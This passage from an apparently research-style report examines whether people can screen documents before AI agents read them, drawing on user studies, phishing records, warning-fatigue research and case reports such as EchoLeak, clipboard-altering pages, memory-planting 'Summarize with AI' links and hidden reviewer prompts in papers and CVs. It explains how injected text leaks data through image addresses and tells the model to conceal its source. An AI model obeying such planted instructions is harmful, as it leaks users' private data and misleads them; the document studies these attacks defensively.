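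Fifteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if 18% of such readers could spot the instruction, a group of fifteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. The participants were also all aged 23 to 30 and came from one European university, mostly from technical subjects.

The wording of the task is a bigger limitation. Someone at a user gate knows that an agent is about to read the file, and may look harder than someone tidying up the prose. Kao and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They did ask language models whether each README was safe. GPT-4o, by now an old model, flagged nine in ten of the files with an injected instruction and none of the harmless ones, but only three in ten when the instruction was on a linked page. The human participants weren't asked that question, so the study can't show that software answers it better than people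 do.

But many people attach a README just to install a project, and don't read it even for clarity. A detection rate near zero is a reasonable guess for them.

People also accept malicious text when they have a chance to refuse it. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in the United States use an invented person's details to do ordinary tasks on airline, car rental, health and other websites. The researchers built traps into the tasks. One was a pop-up privacy policy with malicious commands in the fine print and a plausible reason for collecting data that the task didn't need. The researchers had told participants to avoid privacy violations, but 38 of the 39 accepted the policy, and 35 of them went on to type in sensitive information unrelated to the task.

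On the same pages, the attack succeeded in between 18% (OpenAI's Operator) and 74% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the agents' attempts. These rates are only loosely comparable with those for people, because an agent failed if it obeyed a command in the policy, whereas a person failed if they agreed to the policy and then filled in the form.

Participants in this study did not supervise an agent or choose what it would read, and they had little to lose because the data were fictional. But users are in a similar position when VS Code shows them a fetched page for approval before adding it to the chat. They have a long text to read and a button that lets the task continue.

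### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

A user who lets in a hostile document might still notice its effect on the agent's work. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people recruited online. Each participant did three tasks with an agent in a simulated workplace. In one, the agent helped choose the best job candidate from a set of CVs, and a hidden note in one CV skewed the agent's ranking. In another, a hostile email made the agent leak information in a reply and delete the evidence. The attacks almost always worked on the agent, so the experiment measured only whether the person noticed.

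Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe what had happened. The share answering "yes" or "unsure" rose to 20% with a permanent reminder next to the agent's answers, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious.

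The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, a higher rate than in any of the groups. The group rates are probably percentages of tasks, not people. By either measure, most attacks went unnoticed.

The interrupting alert helped most when the user could easily check the result. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more.

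Watching the agent as it works may be more effective. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages that manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes or hidden terms. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched a recording of the agent Operator and could skip ahead if they disagreed with what it did. They avoided the pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time when watching and 33% of the time when acting alone. Across 16 kinds of manipulation, they did better when watching on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The percentages suggest that each figure comes from only about ten people, so the overall direction is more reliable than any single figure.

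The watchers reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they acted alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't identified. They also tended to look only where the agent looked. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

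This is some evidence for checking what an agent does rather than what it reads, since odd behaviour can reveal an attack whose text nobody has noticed. But people lose nothing by stopping a recording, and someone who wants the shopping done may be slower to interrupt.

Programmers who check an agent's code at least know that it may contain errors and that finding them is their job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't catch, and the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second.

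Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect got through, the programmer rated their confidence in the solution at least four out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

The defects in this study were ordinary bugs, and an attacker would presumably hide an instruction more carefully. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. This hints that people stay alert only briefly after a failure, but the 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

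### One dangerous command among dozens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on repeated decisions, with 1,053 paid professional testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

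The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The classifier alone would have stopped most of the commands that the testers caught. The testers might have done better if the classifier had handled the routine prompts and left them only a few to judge, but the experiment didn't test that.

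The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop may be due to differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the command appeared at a random point in the session.

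The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working on a practice project instead of their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Real users don't seem much more selective, since they approve nearly all such prompts, but most of the commands they see are probably harmless.

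Above all, the testers were approving actions, not deciding what the agent could read. A dangerous command is usually short and visible on the tester's screen. An injected instruction may be one sentence in a long document, which should make it harder to catch. But someone who attaches three files a day makes far fewer decisions than the testers did. The 13.6% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for a user gate. The decline with repetition is more likely to apply, at least to products that ask the user to approve every page an agent fetches.

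### Why attention fades, and what slows it

People respond less to a prompt or warning as they see it repeatedly, and this habituation begins almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

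*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by members of the same group, then followed 15 people through a working week. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned their brains at the same time each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. The researchers conclude that the cause is an automatic response of the brain and not carelessness, which suggests that telling people to concentrate will do little good.

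The main remedy tested in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) was to keep changing how a warning looks. One version had a red background, another a symbol, and others jiggled or grew as they appeared. The study measured the effect in eye fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Within a session, an unchanging warning drew about 0.31 fewer fixations with each repeat, and a changing one about 0.20 fewer. Across the whole week, the declines were closer, at roughly 0.12 and 0.09 fixations per showing.

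The first experiment measured eye fixations rather than decisions, and its participants saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner. The second experiment in the same paper was more realistic. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built, and they saw about five permission warnings a day. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They had passed a quiz on the four permissions and knew they might lose course credit if they made too many mistakes.

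At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those who saw the same design every time rejected 55%, and those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Changing the design thus prevented about two thirds of the decline. The benefit lasted through the experiment's 15 working days, and nobody measured it after that. *SoK* (2022), a survey of phishing research, predicts that changing warnings will eventually lose their effect too.

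The students had an easier task than a user who checks documents for an agent. They knew exactly which four phrases to look for, and about a third of the warnings contained one. No such list exists for hostile instructions, and the user may go months without seeing one.

A designer can also try to force the user to pay attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who studied dialogs designed to do this, measured how much people stop reading a message they have seen many times. They showed participants the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately in the 2013 experiment, according to Vance and colleagues' summary. A 2014 follow-up found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Both experiments took place in a single session, so they didn't test whether forcing attention still works after weeks of use.

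Other ways of slowing the user down have had some success. In one laboratory study that Vance and colleagues review, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons kept changing places. In another experiment, which *SoK* describes, people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. The delay made them less susceptible to phishing, but the task took longer. A few seconds is too short to read the linked page, though it may be enough to read the web address.

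Interrupting people with a warning can work well. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites an earlier study in which 79% of participants heeded warnings that blocked their way, compared with 13% for warnings they could ignore. But a browser shows a blocking warning only when software already has a reason to distrust the site. A user gate asks about every document, so being asked is no evidence that a particular document is dangerous.

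*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may ignore similar ones elsewhere. If an agent asks for permission to run dozens of harmless commands, its user may therefore get used to approving prompts without reading them, including the one about a web page's content.

### What a direct test would need

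Together, these experiments are good evidence that people rarely notice an attack they aren't looking for, and that repetition makes them worse at noticing one even when they know what to look for. None of the experiments involved deciding whether an agent may read a document.

A direct test would give participants a task they want to finish, an agent to help with it and a series of mostly harmless documents to let in or refuse. Participants should know that the agent may act on what it reads. Some could also see an example of an injected instruction beforehand. If that group did much better, it would suggest that people like those in the README study can recognise an attack but don't think to look for one.

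Some of the attacks should be invisible on an ordinary screen. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDF files, mentions doctored fonts, which display one set of characters while the software extracts another. Even a careful reader could not detect this from the displayed page. The test should therefore compare people who see the document as it normally appears with people who see the text the model will receive, and check whether the second group can make sense of that text.

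An experiment on human gatekeepers would also have to separate the benefit of good judgement from the benefit of reading less, so a fair comparison is an agent that reads the same number of documents from a fixed list of sources. Researchers should also count the harmless documents that people refuse, because someone who rejects everything keeps out all malicious text but also prevents the agent from doing its work.

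A test of habituation should run for weeks, with a hostile document appearing rarely and at a random point, which makes it expensive. If each participant sees one such document, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 5% and 10%.

Finally, the researchers would have to give every hostile document, including those that participants refused, to current models to find out which attacks would have worked.

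## Field studies: phishing, warnings and repeated approval

People in an experiment know they are being watched and usually have little at stake. Employers and software companies, by contrast, have recorded what people do on ordinary working days, often for tens of thousands of people at a time. None of these records covers a user gate directly, but they show how often people open what a stranger sends, continue past a warning, or approve what a coding agent proposes.

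### Fake phishing emails at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails to find out who falls for them. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, used such a programme at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight different emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The employees knew the company ran such exercises, but not that a study was under way. Five of the emails linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. All eight imitated mass phishing, such as parcel notices, and none was tailored to a particular person.

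Lain and colleagues counted clicks separately from "dangerous actions", mainly entering a password on the fake site or enabling macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.1%, so nearly three quarters of the clicks led to one. The company didn't check whether the passwords were real, so a few people may have deliberately entered fake ones. Over the 15 months, 32% of the employees clicked at least once and 25% took at least one dangerous action.

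These averages combine employees who saw no warning with the two thirds who saw one above every fake email. The three groups were almost equal in size, so each group's rates can be estimated from the published counts. Employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 7.6%. Among those who saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, the rates were 3.6% and 2.5%. A longer warning that listed the reasons did not do significantly better. The company could place these warnings accurately because it had written the emails. A user gate with no information about a document can't do that, so the rates without a warning are the fairer comparison.

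Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through eight monthly emails in 2023. They counted any click as a failure and did not measure what people did next. The click rate depended heavily on the message, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a notice about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. The average across all the emails was about 13%.

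Training barely reduced the failure rate. Employees in four of the five groups saw a training page whenever they clicked a phishing link, while those in the fifth saw only an error message. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may explain much of why the training had so little effect. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the half of the staff eligible for a voluntary training page after a mistake took more dangerous actions than the other half (2,730 against 2,155).

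Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, gave staff at an American financial technology firm a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training. They then sent each of the 12,511 people one fake phishing email. Training had no significant effect, though the untrained group had only 462 members, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Staff clicked on 7% of the emails that were easy to spot and 15% of the hard ones.

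*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and, in campaigns that recorded password submissions, entered a password in 3.0% of cases. A person who clicks on a phishing link usually has a second chance to notice something wrong, when the fake page asks for a password. Someone who attaches a hostile invoice has no such chance, because the outcome then depends on whether the model follows the hidden instruction. Click rates are therefore a closer match than password submissions for letting a document through a user gate, although they include people who opened a link out of curiosity and would have gone no further.

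Even the click rates may be too low for this purpose, because they include emails that nobody opened, whereas a person at a user gate already has the document in front of them. In the university's campaigns that tracked opening, staff opened about 35% of the messages.

### From one click to near-certain entry

If each recipient has the same chance *p* of falling for a message, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is

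1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a phishing email succeeds with 3% of recipients, an attacker who sends it to 100 people has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The least effective email in the hospital study succeeded with 1.8% of recipients, which would still give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success among 200 people.

Large organisations receive far more hostile mail than that. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, according to the article, some 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through. At the 1.8% rate, staff would click on 270 of those a month.

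The formula is less accurate for one person over time, because some people click repeatedly. In the hospital study, about 66% of employees would have clicked at least once in eight months if clicks had been independent and occurred at the average rate. In fact, 56% did, up from 9.7% after the first month. At the university, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people rather than to an effect of the earlier click.

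A user gate may thus protect a careful person working alone fairly well, but it can still be a weak boundary for a company, because the attacker needs only one employee to let the document in. One month's results also overstate how many people are careful. Most of the hospital's employees avoided the first email, but many of them clicked on a later one.

An attack can also fail after a person admits a hostile document. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice to 1,000 bookkeepers, a tenth of them give it to their agents, and the hidden instruction has a 2% chance of working on each agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. They probably aren't independent, though. If all the bookkeepers use the same model, a document that fails against one agent will probably fail against most of the others, while a successful attack may be repeated many times.

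### Found USB drives

People will also bring unknown content into a computer when no phishing email has asked them to. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues spent April 2015 leaving 297 USB drives in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places around a University of Illinois campus. Some had a label such as "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and others had a set of keys or a return address attached. The files on them were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the team could tell when somebody opened one while online.

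People took 290 of the drives and opened files on at least 135, or 45% of all those dropped. The first person did so within six minutes of the drop. Since someone can plug in a drive without opening a file, the share plugged into a computer is between 45% and 98%.

In a survey that appeared with the files, 68% of respondents said they had connected the drive to find its owner, and 18% mentioned curiosity. Roughly consistent with this, people opened files on 29% of the drives that had a return address, compared with 45% of the unlabelled ones, though the difference could be due to chance. But curiosity soon took over for many people. When a drive contained both the supposed owner's CV and holiday photos, nearly half opened a photo first.

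Two thirds of respondents took no precautions. Ten scanned the drive with antivirus software, and five trusted their computer to protect them. Another five used either a computer they were willing to sacrifice or a university computer, which only moved the risk to the university.

The finders came up with their own sensible reason to open the files. Someone who downloads a spreadsheet template or a troubleshooting guide and hands it to an agent is in much the same position. The comparison is limited, because a lost drive appeals to helpfulness in a way that a web page doesn't, and the finders were all on one campus more than a decade ago. But they could at least see that the drive was out of place, while a template that turns up in a search looks like what the user was searching for.

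### Browser warnings that people heeded

People don't ignore every warning, and the best evidence for this comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, collected data on 25.4 million warnings that users of Firefox and Chrome saw in the course of ordinary browsing. Some warned that a site was known for phishing or for spreading malicious software. Others, called SSL warnings after the encryption protocol involved, appeared when the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure. Users could continue to the site in every case. The share of warnings they clicked through was:

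| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back. Akhawe and Felt contrast this with earlier laboratory studies, in which people ignored most warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The same bias may have made people look worse in some of the experiments on agents.

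Chrome's click-through rate for insecure connections isn't directly comparable with Firefox's, because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on each visit. Someone who turned back from one site but continued to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Many of these warnings were also false alarms caused by badly configured sites, so continuing was often reasonable. Still, there were signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL warning more often and faster than the rarer types, and nearly half of all decisions to continue took less than 1.5 seconds.

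The design of a warning also affected whether people heeded it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's warning in simpler words, made the button for leaving the site bright blue, and hid the way to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the new version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. More people followed the design's recommendation, but in surveys they still showed a poor understanding of the danger.

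A user gate can borrow this technique only if the software can recommend a choice. A browser can steer everyone away from a suspect connection because leaving is usually safe and users seldom lose much by it. An editor can't steer its users the same way on every document, because they couldn't work if they refused them all, and the gate would do nothing if they accepted them all.

Later studies also give a more favourable picture of users than the word "fatigue" suggests. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people just as they responded to real warnings. Their reasons varied widely with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation accounted for the bad decisions. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) combined data from over 100 million Chrome installations with 25,706 survey responses about permission prompts,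 such as requests to use the camera. Most respondents gave a rational reason for their decision, although people can find a reason afterwards for a click they barely thought about.

Google (2024) split Chrome's download warnings into two levels, "suspicious" and "dangerous", and reports that users then bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly, though it gives no figures. Chrome also used to ask users who had chosen stronger protection for permission before sending each suspicious file for a deeper scan. It now usually scans such files without asking, since these users had already agreed to the scans in general.

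Any prompt also depends on users knowing which program it comes from. In *Who am I Talking to?*, Harbach and Johnson (2026) measured on a large scale whether users knew this for real security and privacy prompts. Adding a "Security & Privacy" label to Android's permission prompts did not help people identify the source, and they conclude that relying on users to recognise a trusted interface is fragile. Roesner and colleagues' buttons avoid part of this problem because the operating system checks that the click is real, whether or not the user knows which program drew the button.

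### Approvals in everyday use of Claude Code

The largest published record of everyday approvals for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. By default, these prompts appear before the agent runs a command or changes a file, but not when it reads one, so the figures measure how often users approve the agent's actions, not the content it reads.

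Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allow any command at all, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

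Such a rule can let in content as well as permit actions. A Python program can download a web page and print its text into the model's context. A developer who wants fewer interruptions and so allows all Python programs has therefore also agreed to let the agent read any page it can reach that way, probably without realising it.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If most are safe, careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous, and approve 97%. The careful user might refuse all five, plus 25 harmless commands they didn't want, while the careless user might refuse 30 at random and would most likely approve all five dangerous ones.

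We can only tell them apart if we know which prompts they refused, so Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions where a classifier made the decisions. This suggests that people approve damaging actions in real work. But flagged sessions aren't typical, users had chosen which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm.

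When Claude Code shows the same users a plan of what it intends to do, they reject it 39% of the time. Most of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security. A plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language, and users can disagree with it in many ways, whereas they have little to object to in a routine command. Still, the figure shows that people who approve nearly everything in one kind of dialog will read and push back in another.

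Chrome's records show an even sharper contrast. *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021) reports that desktop users accepted only 10% of websites' requests to send notifications, and Android users 21%. Acceptance was this low even though the prompts are frequent and easy to accept, so habit alone doesn't lead people to click "yes". A simpler explanation is that people mostly approve what they want. Few visitors want notifications from a site, while a developer who has given an agent a task wants its commands to run.

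People would presumably do the same at a user gate, often rejecting content unrelated to their task and admitting nearly everything that seemed useful for it.

### Where the comparison with phishing breaks down

OpenAI's comparison with phishing works well for an email that carries a hostile file, and the click rates above are a reasonable guide to how often people would open it. The comparison is weaker for the file itself.

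Phishing training teaches people to look for signs of phishing. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on the number of visible cues, such as spelling mistakes, suspicious web addresses and odd formatting, and on how well the message fits what the recipient normally receives at work. The emails that are hardest to recognize as phishing have few cues and fit well.

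The stationery invoice with its line of grey type would count as hard on both parts. It comes from the bookkeeper's usual supplier, concerns a real order and has no spelling mistakes. Unlike even the hardest phishing email, it doesn't ask the reader to do anything harmful. The bookkeeper may check that the sender is genuine, that no link leads to a strange site and that nobody is asking for a password. All of these things are true of the invoice, because the instruction in grey type is meant for the agent.

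A person who has learned to distrust urgent requests may therefore have no reason to distrust this document. If so, phishing studies understate how often people would let hostile content through. The README experiment fits this view, since its readers missed plainly visible instructions.

Some differences favour the defender. A phisher who obtains a password has usually succeeded, whereas a hostile document that gets past the user still has to work on the model, and the best current models resist most attempts. The attacker may also not know which model will read the document or what tools it will have. A user who knows about prompt injection could learn to look for text addressed to an AI system, which is easier to recognise than a well-made phishing message, though this would help mainly against crude attacks.

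Employees who spot a phishing email can also report it, but they may not notice a hidden instruction. In the 15-month study, staff had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and Lain and colleagues found that these reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes of its launch. Rozema and Davis compared the time of the first report with the time of the first click for each combination of email and training group. In 36% to 55% of these combinations, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. One employee's report can therefore protect colleagues who would have been fooled. If nobody can see that an invoice is hostile, no early report will protect the bookkeepers who receive it later.

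A better habit would be to ask who could have written or altered a file before giving it to an agent. This might make a developer more cautious about a guide from an unknown website. But for a bookkeeper, the answer is always an outsider, and rejecting all such files would mean processing no invoices.

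## Case reports: attacks that use the person's own action

Phishing records show how readily people open what a stranger sends, but not what happens when they pass it to an AI system. Case reports provide some evidence of this, describing both demonstrations by researchers and methods that companies, job applicants, conference organisers and criminals have used in practice. One well-known attack didn't need the user to choose anything, and it is the best example of what a user gate can prevent.

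### EchoLeak: an email nobody chose

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs created an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches the user's mail and files to answer questions, so an attacker only had to send the email and wait for the user to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because it read like a business request to a human recipient.

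When an employee later asked Copilot about a project, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the relevant files. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive details Copilot could find into the web address of an image. When the employee's software tried to load the image, the request sent those details to the attacker. The researchers also had to get around safeguards on links and outside images. The only sign of the attack visible to the employee was what looked like a broken image, and the email also instructed Copilot not to mention where the instructions came from.

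The employee had asked a question about their own work and had made no decision about the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published, and said it had no evidence of real attacks.

A user gate would have kept this email out of Copilot's context, because someone asking about a project has no reason to attach a stranger's message. But the gate would also have made Copilot much less useful, since people want it to find things they have forgotten or never read. The protection also depends on what counts as the user's choice. Reddy and Gujral give "Summarize my recent emails" as a typical request. If a product treats that as permission to read the whole inbox, the hostile email would still enter the context.

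### A copied passage with something added

A web page can change text as a person copies it to paste into a prompt, even though selecting the words themselves seems to give them more control. Samoilenko demonstrated this in 2023 in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. When a visitor copies a passage, code on the page can intercept the copy and put different text on the clipboard. In the demonstration, the clipboard held the selected passage plus an instruction to ChatGPT.

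The visitor unknowingly pasted the instruction along with the paragraph, so ChatGPT received both as part of the user's own message. The instruction was to add a transparent one-pixel image to the answer, with data from the chat in the image's address. An attacker could also request such an image in every later answer, so one careless paste could expose the rest of the conversation.

Samoilenko found it fairly easy to extract the user's earlier prompts or code this way, but very difficult to extract passwords. The same instruction sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The attack was a demonstration, and Samoilenko reported no real victims.

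Willison (2023) described the attack in a blog post that April and later added that mitigation had begun in December. Stopping a chatbot from loading such images blocks one way for data to leak, but a web page can still alter what its visitors copy. In ClickFix attacks, criminals use the same trick to make people run harmful commands.

The user can see the added text after pasting it, and Samoilenko recommends a quick look before sending. But a user could easily miss an addition in the middle of a long passage.

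### Links that write the user's prompt

Many AI assistants accept links that already contain a prompt. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using such links for covert advertising. When a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a website or in an email, their assistant opens with a prompt to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Some also tried to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one.

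The reader thinks they are asking only for a summary, but the assistant also receives an instruction that may affect its recommendations weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the click. The laboratories' rule that attachments have no authority doesn't help, because the whole prompt arrives as the user's own message. A real user might also well ask the assistant to remember a favourite source.

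The user can notice the prompt before clicking, because the full text is in the web address that appears when the pointer rests on the button. But few people read a long address to the end, and Microsoft says the prompt runs automatically after the click.

These were real attempts, but the report doesn't show how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and says several previously reported behaviours no longer occur. Users can review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

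Attackers can also use a link to steal data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* describes a flaw in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot that passed text from a link directly to Copilot as a prompt. Combined with two other weaknesses, the flaw could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by the time the researchers published in June 2026.

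The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. An employee who checked the domain before clicking would have been reassured. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak needed the user to act, but an attacker who writes to enough employees can expect one to click.

### Papers and CVs with hidden text

In 2025, a researcher reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 scientific preprints. The instructions were meant to produce a favourable review if a scientist reviewing the paper gave it to a chatbot. The scientist would have believed they were attaching an ordinary manuscript.

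Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, collected more examples from the web, including 65 CVs. Almost all of the CVs contained an instruction for the model to recommend the candidate. An author can hide text by making it white on a white page, shrinking it, placing it under an image or beyond the edge of the page, or using a font that displays its letters as blanks. The collection shows that people use these methods, but not whether anyone got a job or a good review as a result.

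Better evidence comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which used the trick against its own reviewers in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted paper telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

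*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 506 of these reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with a model's help, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person checked every case, and the organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

These reviewers had attached a file on purpose and had a strong reason to be careful. The method was public for almost the entire review period. They still missed the instruction in the paper and submitted reviews containing the phrases it had produced. The figures show that hundreds of machine learning experts missed the instruction in real work. They don't give a rate at which people miss hidden text, because the organisers can't know how many others noticed the instruction and deleted it.

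The models were no better as a second line of defence. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was harmless, so this figure doesn't predict how often a model would leak data. It is more relevant to attacks that seek only a kinder review, since that request is equally mild.

### Software that looks for hidden text

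PhantomLint, the tool Murray built, compares what a program extracts from a document with what a person could see. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then makes an image of that part of the page and uses character recognition to turn the visible letters back into text. If the suspicious words are missing from the recognized text, they must be hidden in the document.

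The tool found the hidden prompts in all 26 test documents that Murray made and in all 113 real ones. It correctly ignored six documents in which the prompt was visible. Among 3,257 papers that ICML accepted in 2025, it raised three alarms, all false. Checking a paper took a little over a minute on average.

PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents calls for some caution. Murray found most of these documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, several of which closely match the tool's own list. An attacker who used different wording might escape the first step, and then the tool would never compare the two versions. ICML's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in papers they had accepted that year. Either the authors had removed the prompts from the published versions or PhantomLint missed them.

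The stationery invoice would probably pass as well. Its grey line about printer ink doesn't resemble anything on the list, and the type may be large enough for the software to read. PhantomLint looks for text that nobody could see, but the bookkeeper missed a line they could have seen, as did the readers in the README experiment.

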